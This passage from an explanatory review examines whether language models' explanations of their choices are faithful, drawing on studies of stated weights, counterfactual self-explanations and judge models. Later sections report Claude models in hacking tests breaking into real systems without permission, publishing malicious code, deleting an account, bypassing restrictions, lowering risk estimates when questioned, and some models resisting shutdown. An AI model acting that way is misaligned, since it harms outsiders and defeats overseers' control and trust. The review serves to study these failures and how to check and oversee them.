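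When the foil is C, the reported weights imply that the model should have booked C, so they can't provide a reason for booking the other hotel, and a model that gave one would have to make it up. C also exposes the mistake, because refusing it sets a limit on the weight, as the refused routes did for the delivery robot, and shows that a kilometre counts for at least £40. An overseer with a list of reported weights should therefore look for alternatives that score higher on those weights than the model's choice, and see whether the model takes them.

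The correlations in these studies don't show how often such mistakes occur. A tradeoff depends on the ratio between weights, which a correlation doesn't measure. If a model reported every weight as 30 higher than it was, the correlation between reported and actual weights would still be perfect. But actual weights of 10 and 20 would be reported as 40 and 50, so the second attribute would seem to count 1.25 times as much as the first instead of twice as much.

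Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured something closer to the mistake about hotel B. They had models from four families, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. The models also said which attribute had mattered most. The weights that Freedman and Toni fitted to each model's choices predicted 80% of its choices on new problems. The model named the attribute that mattered most according to those weights only 61% of the time.

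Some of these mismatches are not serious. When the two most important attributes mattered almost equally, the models' answers disagreed with the fitted weights in 42% of cases, but when one was clearly ahead, they disagreed in only 11%. The fitted weights could also be wrong, so Freedman and Toni tested them on 314 cases of disagreement by removing one attribute from the description of both options. Removing the attribute that the fitted weights indicated changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one that the model had named changed it in 36%. The models' answers were therefore somewhat informative, but an overseer would have done better to rely on the fitted weights.

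Mismatches may also occur on attributes that an organisation would be embarrassed to rely on. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' stated reasoning with the weights fitted to their credit decisions, and found that the two differed on applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status.

### Stated priorities under conflict

Other researchers have asked about broader values, such as security or kindness, instead of the attributes of a flat. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

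In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values. They then had them choose between courses of action, each expressing a different value, in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only .32, compared with .41 for 47 people who did the same tasks.

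Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. In concrete conflicts, all ten gave more priority to tradition and to the welfare of people close to them than they had on the questionnaire, and nine gave less to power and to conformity.

These mismatches are weaker evidence of false reporting than those in the studies of weights. Plunkett and colleagues asked about the same kind of decision the model had to make, whereas questionnaires cover life in general. Someone can sincerely value equality and still put their family first in a particular dispute. An overseer should therefore ask about the decision at hand, because a model's general account of its values predicts little about how it will make a specific tradeoff.

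The result also depends on which answers the model may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values in 24 models. When a model had to pick one value from every pair, the two rankings often matched poorly. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their priorities, and left those answers out of the ranking. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about .2 to about .7. Many of the forced answers seem to have expressed no real priority.

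But when the models could also decline to choose in the concrete dilemmas, many of them did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. The remaining choices were too few to rank the values. A model that answers "it depends" may be right, as the delivery robot was when it had only a range of weights and could not rank its routes. If an overseer insists on a number, the model may give one that it does not use to choose.

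Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own stated rankings as instructions. For many models, including all those from Anthropic's Claude family, this widened the gap between their rankings and their choices.

### From one choice to a task with many steps

Plunkett and colleagues made the question testable by simplifying the choice. The chooser's rule was always a weighted sum, and the model could answer only with five numbers. A model that required a hotel within 2 km and then took the cheapest could not have reported that rule in this format. In Morris and colleagues' studies, only 40% of participants used a weighted sum, while the rest used shortcuts such as considering just one attribute. Morris and colleagues therefore asked people which method they had used as well as which weights, and an overseer could ask a model the same.

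The experiments also offered only two options at a time, so they could not have detected a rule like the mining agent's, under which a third site changes the choice between the other two. And the prompt listed every attribute as a number, whereas an agent has to find its options and estimate their attributes. An accurate report of its weights will not reveal that it underestimated the noise.

Agents also make many choices in a row, and *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes the values of autonomous agents as largely unexplored. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) provide some evidence of what changes when a model acts as an agent. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. They presented the same conflicts in several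 formats, from a choice between two letters to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search with software tools.

The shortest version of the conflict worked much like a choice between flats. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, which Jaipersaud and Creager had measured separately, had additive effects on the model's preferences and together explained more than half of the variation in them. When the model chose a letter and then had to act on its choice with a tool, the action nearly always matched the letter.

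The longer versions were less predictable. The model did harm more often when it had to respond by using a tool instead of writing freely, and less often when it had to discover the conflict for itself. That decrease mostly did not come from refusals; in many runs, the model neither did the harm nor refused to do it. Suppose an overseer asked why such an agent had left an executive alone rather than blackmailing them to protect its goal. If the agent never found the email that would have made blackmail possible, the answer "Because blackmail is too harmful" could accurately report its weights and still be a false explanation of what it did in that run.

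An agent can also stop following its priorities partway through a task. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate websites and apps through the screen. In their written reasoning, the agents endorsed the values in their instructions, but eye-catching items on the page easily drew them into actions that did not fit those values. If the hotel agent booked the first place it saw in a large advertisement, its weights on price, noise and distance would not explain the booking, even if it reported all three correctly.

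## Language models asked what would have changed their decision

An overseer can check a single reason a language model gives with as little as one more run, compared with the dozens of controlled choices needed to check its reported weights. An answer that meets Lipton's condition cites a difference between the fact and the foil, and if that difference settled the choice, removing it should change the choice. The overseer should do the rerun in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its first answer and stick to it.

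This test is stricter than Lipton's condition. The hotel model counts each decibel of noise as £2 and each kilometre as £80. In a choice between two hotels, it books the one that is £30 cheaper and a kilometre nearer than hotel B, but 20 decibels noisier. Price and distance are both genuine reasons for this choice, but only distance is necessary to it. If B cut its price by £30, the model would still book the first hotel, because the kilometre counts for £80 and the noise for only £40. If B were a kilometre closer instead, the model would switch, because B's quietness would then outweigh its higher price.

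Price was sufficient in a limited sense, since a model given only the two prices would have booked the same hotel. An overseer who removes one difference at a time may therefore wrongly dismiss a real reason, because the remaining reasons were enough to produce the same choice.

### Giving the foil what it lacked

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this kind of test on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received short profiles of several candidates and picked the one that answered a question. It then named the rival it had ruled out and the fact missing from that rival's profile. Rastogi added that fact to the profile and asked the question again.

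In one case, the question was which film's director had died later. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model chose that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original choice. The date came from another film's profile, but that didn't matter, because the model's only stated reason for ruling out the film was that the information was missing.

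The results were mixed across many such cases. When three of the models chose among four candidates and only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the other. The difference was not significant for the other three models, or when the first three chose among six candidates.

With six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence was more likely to make the model choose the rival it had named than a candidate it had never mentioned. This was the clearest effect, and it had nothing to do with the model's reason. An overseer who supplies the missing fact and sees the choice change could therefore credit the reason for an effect that any extra sentence might have had, so they also need to try an irrelevant edit in the same place. Some reasons can be rejected without a rerun, because in about 32% of specific complaints the profile already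 contained the fact that the model said was missing.

### Asking for the smallest change

An overseer can also ask the model what would have changed its decision. For a tradeoff, the most useful answer is the smallest change that would have produced the foil, because it marks the point at which the model switches. For the travel program, that point was a Madrid fare of £175. An answer of £400 would be true but useless, because the direct flight would then have been both cheaper and more punctual. If the answer were £150, the manager would calculate a weight of £7.78 a point instead of £5, and a rerun at that fare would show the program still booking Madrid.

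Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found both kinds of mistake in seven language models. The models made three kinds of prediction:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, given their age and education
- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

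Each dataset contained every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 of them. Mayne and colleagues could find the smallest change that would reverse any of a model's predictions by asking it about every combination.

They then asked the model how each case would have to differ for it to predict the opposite. An answer was valid if the model reversed its prediction when shown the altered case in a new conversation. It was minimal if no smaller change would have worked. They measured any overshoot as a share of the distance between the dataset's extremes.

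When the models could propose any change, their answers nearly always reversed the prediction, which made them valid, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time. But when it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet over four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers no longer reversed the prediction. On the income data, average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%.

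| o3's answers | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot when any change would do | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Average overshoot of valid answers when asked for the smallest change | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Share that were exactly the smallest change, when asked for it | 26% | 24% | 18% |

The few valid answers to the second request were close to the switching point, but an overseer couldn't have identified them without rerunning the model. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

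The pattern held when Mayne and colleagues measured distance in three other ways, reworded each request 20 times and turned on random sampling. Several of these checks used only Llama 3.3 70B and the house prices. Unstable predictions don't explain the failures, since 91% of Llama's invalid answers on the income task remained invalid under all 50 wordings the researchers tried. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the best models, since o3 could always tell which of four cases was closest to a given one.

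The models may not have approached the task as predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model compared possible changes carefully but treated the prediction as another system's. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The tasks were also very simple, and a real decision with dozens of features would presumably be harder.

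### Results from newer studies

Later work shows that models can often find a change that would alter their decision. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and the edits were mostly small. But nobody can list every possible film review, so the study could not show whether a smaller edit would have worked. The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are also older than some of those that Mayne and Kearns tested.

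When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits overlapped more with the evidence people had marked as important but reversed the model's classification less often. A prompt that makes explanations look more sensible can therefore make them less accurate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had a second model predict how the first would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing the first model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the second model's errors, depending on which model wrote the explanation. But explanations written by other models that had given the same answer were about nine-tenths as helpful. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a sensible reason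 for the answer, and only a little from anything the first model knew about itself.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the errors. These are the decisions where an overseer would most want to know the tradeoff.

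Models do worse when asked how they generally behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The predictions barely correlated with behaviour (0.04), though the correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted behaviour just as well (0.28), and larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had models predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their most common answer. Some smaller models improved on a simple baseline by more than several stronger ones did.

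Training may help. *Macro* (2026) reports that training models to prefer better counterfactuals made their answers valid more often without making the proposed changes larger. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the results of thousands of edits to real prompts. The models became better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour, even with prompts from a new source. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), however, fine-tuned models that had correctly identified an influential factor still struggled to include it in their explanations.

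Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need the model's prediction. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After an investigating program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars. An overseer can therefore use a model's answer to decide which edit to try first, then rerun the model to see the result.

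None of this establishes whether the strongest models of late 2026 can find their own switching points. For now, an overseer has reason to treat a model's explanation as a fair guide to which factors mattered, but not to how much those factors would have had to change to alter the decision.

### Testing the factors a model cites

An overseer can ask a model which factors mattered most, instead of what would have changed its decision, and then test those factors. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this with eight model configurations: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model read 18 facts about a client and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk, from 1 to 5, of prompts that each contained three or four risky passages, such as an attempted jailbreak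 or a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model listed the three factors that had influenced it most.

The researchers gave each factor two scores. Its necessity is how often the decision changed when they altered that factor alone. Its sufficiency is how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the others. For clients, they replaced the other 17 facts with "unknown" but left the list of advisors in place.

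| | Advisor recommendation | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses where an uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses where an uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The figures for advisors look worse than they are because they compare the strongest of 15 uncited factors with the weakest of three cited ones. With only three trials per score, some uncited factors would come out ahead by luck. On average, the three cited factors had a necessity of 0.58 and the three strongest uncited ones 0.56. Some facts about a client, such as income and net worth, also overlap, so changing one may not change the recommendation, just as cutting hotel B's price did not change the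 booking. A reader can reasonably conclude that the three cited factors mattered, but not that they mattered most.

When explaining their risk ratings, the models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. An operator who relied on the explanations to decide what to monitor would concentrate on the wrong passages.

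With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 left out a more sufficient factor in 76% of its advisor recommendations, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ordering of the factors it cited did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

### The replacement is another foil

To test whether a client's age mattered, Pawar and colleagues replaced it with another value, usually the most different one available, so that a client in the youngest age group moved to the oldest. Moving the client up one group and replacing the age with "unknown" would each have tested a different claim. Gijsbers proposed a fuller form of answer, "A rather than B, because C rather than D". Here, the replacement value is D. A model's answer "because of the client's age" leaves out D, so the experimenter has to supply it.

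The choice of replacement makes a large difference. In a separate check on two Claude models, replacing the risk that the model had cited first with a different kind of risk changed the rating 71% of the time, compared with 31% when the replacement was another wording of the same risk. With rewording, replacing the second or third risk on the list changed the rating about as often as replacing the first (33% and 31%), so the stated order no longer matched how much each risk affected the rating. The frequent changes after rewording are also worrying, because an explanation that names only the kind of risk can't account for them. Some of the changes may have been small, since the researchers counted a shift of one point as a change.

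For a tradeoff, the overseer should pick a replacement value that tests a difference close to the one they care about. Making the nearer hotel £200 more expensive won't show whether the hotel model would pay £20 to save a kilometre.

The necessity score also counts a switch to any of the other 12 advisors, so it tests why the model recommended this advisor rather than someone else, but not why it preferred this advisor to a particular alternative. If the hotel model can choose from all four of its original hotels and its first choice becomes £50 more expensive, it will switch to hotel A. This shows that price mattered but does not explain why the model preferred its first choice to B. To test an answer about B, the overseer has to find out what would make the model choose B.

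### When asking for a reason changes the choice

All these methods assume that the model would have made the same decision if nobody had asked for a reason. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that this is often false. They had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, where one gamble might be a 70% chance of $100. The models either gave only their choice or also explained it, in one sentence or mathematically.

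Models built for conversation changed their choices noticeably. With a one-sentence explanation, most of them came closer to choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff, but a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from that choice with either kind of explanation. More than half of the models trained for reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were stable.

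The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues did not separate the effect of explaining before choosing from that of explaining afterwards. The order matters to an overseer because a model that writes its reasons first may base its choice on them, so the explanation could be faithful to a decision it would not have made in normal use. A model that explains afterwards can't change its choice, but it can still make up a reason for it.

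The safest procedure is to let the agent decide as it normally would, record the decision, and only then ask for the reason. If the agent always explains itself in normal use, the overseer should test the decisions it makes with explanations. Otherwise, the overseer should run some decisions several times with a request for a reason and several times without, to see whether the request changes the results.

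### "Because" and "despite"

Some models can't explain themselves at all. Companies use language models as judges to screen other models' inputs and outputs, and many of these judges can only return a label such as "harmful". *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain a judge's decisions from outside, in three steps:

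1. A second language model proposes reasons for each label the judge could have given.
2. A standard tool called LIME reruns the judge with various words missing, to find the words that pushed it towards each label.
3. A language model discards any proposed reason that those words don't support.

For example, someone cooking fish asked how to cut their heads off, and a judge labelled the question harmful. The method's explanation was that the judge did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the culinary context and the sincere question. The "despite" clause lists the reasons for the foil, much as the delivery robot's template states what its route gives up. Here it also suggests a fix, which is to tell the judge to make an exception for cooking.

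The check in step 3 doesn't test the reason itself. LIME shows that the words "cut off" affected the label, but not that the judge was reacting to distressing imagery. To test that, someone would have to rewrite the question without the imagery and rerun the judge. The clauses also contain no quantities, so an overseer can't tell how much more culinary context it would have taken to change the label.

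Gajcin and colleagues then merged the explanations of many decisions into a set of general rules and checked how often the rules gave the same label as the judge. Across two judges and seven datasets, agreement ranged from 57% to 98%. Some of the highest figures came from datasets of harmful requests, where a rule that called everything harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

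Accurate rules did not help people much. Eighteen employees saw either these rules or ones from an older method based on single words, then predicted how the judge would label ten prompts. Those with the new rules were right 60% of the time and those with the older ones 58%, which is not a significant difference, although the group with the new rules found them more useful.

### Explanations as arguments

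Given these problems, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026) propose that people making decisions with a model's help should treat its explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than accounts of how it reached its answer. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check whether the evidence is real and whether it supports each diagnosis without knowing what went on inside the model.

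This concedes a lot, because in Miller's terms such an argument justifies the decision but need not explain it. A doctor who accepts the argument has learned that this diagnosis is defensible, but not how the model will weigh the same symptoms in the next patient. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They have not given up on faithfulness, and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

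They also doubt that editing the input is a good test of faithfulness. A language model may answer differently on a second run or after a trivial change such as a missing comma. It may also ignore the edit and answer from its training, or refuse to answer because the edit is unnatural. These are reasons to design the test carefully, but not to abandon it. When Rastogi reran all 1,264 cases without edits, the choice never changed. Rastogi then used the irrelevant sentences to measure how much the models reacted to any added text. If the overseer removes the fact a model cited and the model still gives the same answer from memory, the test has worked, because it has shown that the answer did not depend on that fact.

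Arguments and tests can also work together. If the hotel model says it rejected hotel B because of the distance, the manager can first judge the booking by asking whether a kilometre is worth £80 to the employee, and then check the explanation by moving B closer in a rerun to see whether distance was the reason. When an agent acts alone, nobody can judge its choice in time, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that where the stakes are high, such an agent needs monitoring and stronger guarantees than its own explanations can provide.

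## Deployed agents that carried on instead of stopping

After an agent has worked alone for hours, its overseer usually has to question its choices from a record of what it did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems without permission. The incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

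In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one and deleted a user's account there. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

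An overseer might ask why these models carried on rather than stopping, but "stopping" could mean ending the exercise or leaving outside systems alone. The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another mistake in the setup, and it tried to give up seven more times. "I couldn't stop" is therefore a true answer if the foil is ending the exercise. It doesn't explain why the model broke into someone else's machine rather than leaving it alone, which it could have done.

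### The reason the models gave

When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it accepted the explanation in the models' written reasoning, that they had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in ways that justify its plan, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even if that could do harm.

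Some of the evidence came from comparing Mythos 5's original run with the judgments of separate copies of the model. Anthropic showed the copies the results from the incident one at a time, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result was real, while the original model was working on its task. But the original model considered the question in most of its reasoning, and nearly always concluded that the results were simulated.

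Reruns with one change, which Anthropic started partway through the original runs, provide stronger evidence.

| Model | Change | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
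| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it had evidence that the internet was not simulated. If it had carried on because it thought the internet was simulated, that evidence should have made it stop more often. The evidence did raise the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. Only the flat statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. The better answer to the overseer's question is that Mythos 5 carried on because nothing had proved that the system was real.

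At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic's researchers asked it directly why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of the cases where the model had admitted some chance of real harm, this question led it to insist that there was none. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of them. An overseer who asks a model why it is carrying on may therefore get a more convenient estimate instead of a reason.

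The reruns separated two explanations for Opus 4.7's attacks. The model already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. But it assumed that it had permission, and its attacks fell sharply when it saw signs that it didn't. After the notice, nearly all its remaining activity was read-only. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the access, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

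The research model did stop its attack, after recognising a real company's name. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. By Sober's standard, recognising the company doesn't explain why the model stopped rather than carrying on, because carrying on was far more likely. The real name still mattered, since the model never stopped when Anthropic used a fictional one instead.

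Anthropic then told this model that if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the task by giving a valid reason, and would not be penalised. When rerun from the point where its original target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When rerun from the later point where it had wondered whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The model seems to have carried on originally partly because nobody had told it that stopping was acceptable. But Anthropic added the command, the permission to use it and the promise of no penalty together, so we can't tell from the rerun which of them made the difference.

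Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in this test, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the test and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

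### What the reruns left out

Anthropic describes the way out only for the research model, so we don't know whether Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 would have taken it. It did not rerun the Opus 4.6 incident. None of the reruns in its September assessment varied how much the task mattered or how serious the harm would be. They show that the models would risk harming outsiders to complete a task, but not how much harm they would risk for a given benefit.

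Anthropic did not report rerunning the incidents with the original prompt reworded. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording describes the environment, so a model that finds a connection may conclude that the connection is simulated. The closest test was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

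Anthropic also gave the incident records to other models. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the newer Mythos 5.1 85%, and Opus 5 100%. But at the corresponding point in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. The models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show why one stopped and another didn't.

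A comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 comes closer to Lipton's ideal of comparing an instance with itself. Both came from the same point midway through training, but one then received more training on respecting limits, including tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released version averaged 4.1. Anthropic had tried early versions of this training on Mythos 5 but dropped them, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees found the model much more usable without them. Anthropic now calls dropping them a mistake. An overseer who asks why Mythos 5 carried on rather than stopping should therefore also ask why Anthropic released that version rather than the other.

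Newer models do better, but the reason is also unclear. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they detected that they were being tested.

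### Taking the foil from a published rule

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude models had submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, which makes it harder for outsiders to design their own reruns.

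In cases like these, an overseer can take the foil from a published rule. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, so the overseer can ask, "Why did you work around the restriction rather than fail the task?" Under Anthropic's less specific constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when aims conflict. The natural foil is then stopping or asking a person, although people may disagree about whether getting round a website's limit undermines oversight.

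Such a rule also gives the foil strict priority over the fact. The delivery robot could defend its route by saying that a detour was "not worth" the extra time, but an agent under Microsoft's rule can't defend a workaround that way. "Finishing the task mattered more" might be a faithful explanation, but it would also be an admission that the agent broke the rule.

An agent can still claim that the rule did not apply, as when Opus 4.7 thought it had permission. In Anthropic's simulations, one piece of biased reasoning was that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". This describes the fact as something the rule doesn't forbid. So the overseer should describe the fact in their own words too, and ask, "Why publish the package rather than report that you couldn't complete the task?"

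An agent can give a poor answer without having disobeyed its training. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and the internal research model is not one of them. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. An overseer can still judge an agent by a rule it never learned, but the remedy may then be to teach it the rule.

### When the instructions are unclear

A model may also fail to stop because its instructions conflict. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might not have known whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

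In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined these tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| The model must allow it | 84% |
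| Allowing it takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

If the model had been trying to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more. It also always complied when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. The results therefore favour unclear instructions as the explanation, although they don't rule out a weak preference for survival. One reader objected that the model may still have seen that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. In that case, clearer wording would change what the model does without removing its motive for avoiding shutdown.

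Clear wording may not always be enough to prevent resistance to shutdown, since Palisade's clarified instructions did not end it completely. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that resistance varied with how clear the instruction was and where it appeared.

### Finding the decision to question

In a shutdown test, the overseer knows which decision to ask about, but the Mythos 5 run contained about 1,880 actions. The model committed to publishing the package at around action 70 and did not succeed until around action 1,400. When Anthropic asked the model at different points whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time just after committing to the plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. An overseer who waited until the harm was visible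 to ask would have got a much less candid answer.

The right run can also be hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. It later searched 481 million, using a simple scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models can pick out the decisions in software projects that a person ought to check. Their benchmark has three parts:

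- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's documentation. The reviewing model has to find important behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** changes five behaviours in a project while its existing tests still pass. For example, an answer that had to match exactly may now only need a similar meaning.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses 100 real sessions with coding agents. The reviewing model sees the record up to the point where a user objected, and has to find the decision that needed checking.

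The foil comes from a different source in each part. In SilentSwap, it is the documented behaviour. In FeedbackTrace, it comes from the user's later objection. For example, if an agent deleted saved data while cleaning up, the user may have wanted the data kept. In SpecGAP, the documentation contains no foil, so even after finding the decision, the overseer has to work out what else the agent could have done.

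Sun and colleagues also built a program that groups related evidence and links each piece to its source, so the reviewing model doesn't have to work from the raw record. They compared the two approaches using eight models and three measures for each part of the benchmark, and the program gave better scores in 67 of the 72 comparisons. Even so, no score on the real sessions exceeded 0.61 out of 1, so overseers can't assume that a reviewer will find every important decision. These sessions also cover only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and an agent's most harmful decision may go unnoticed.

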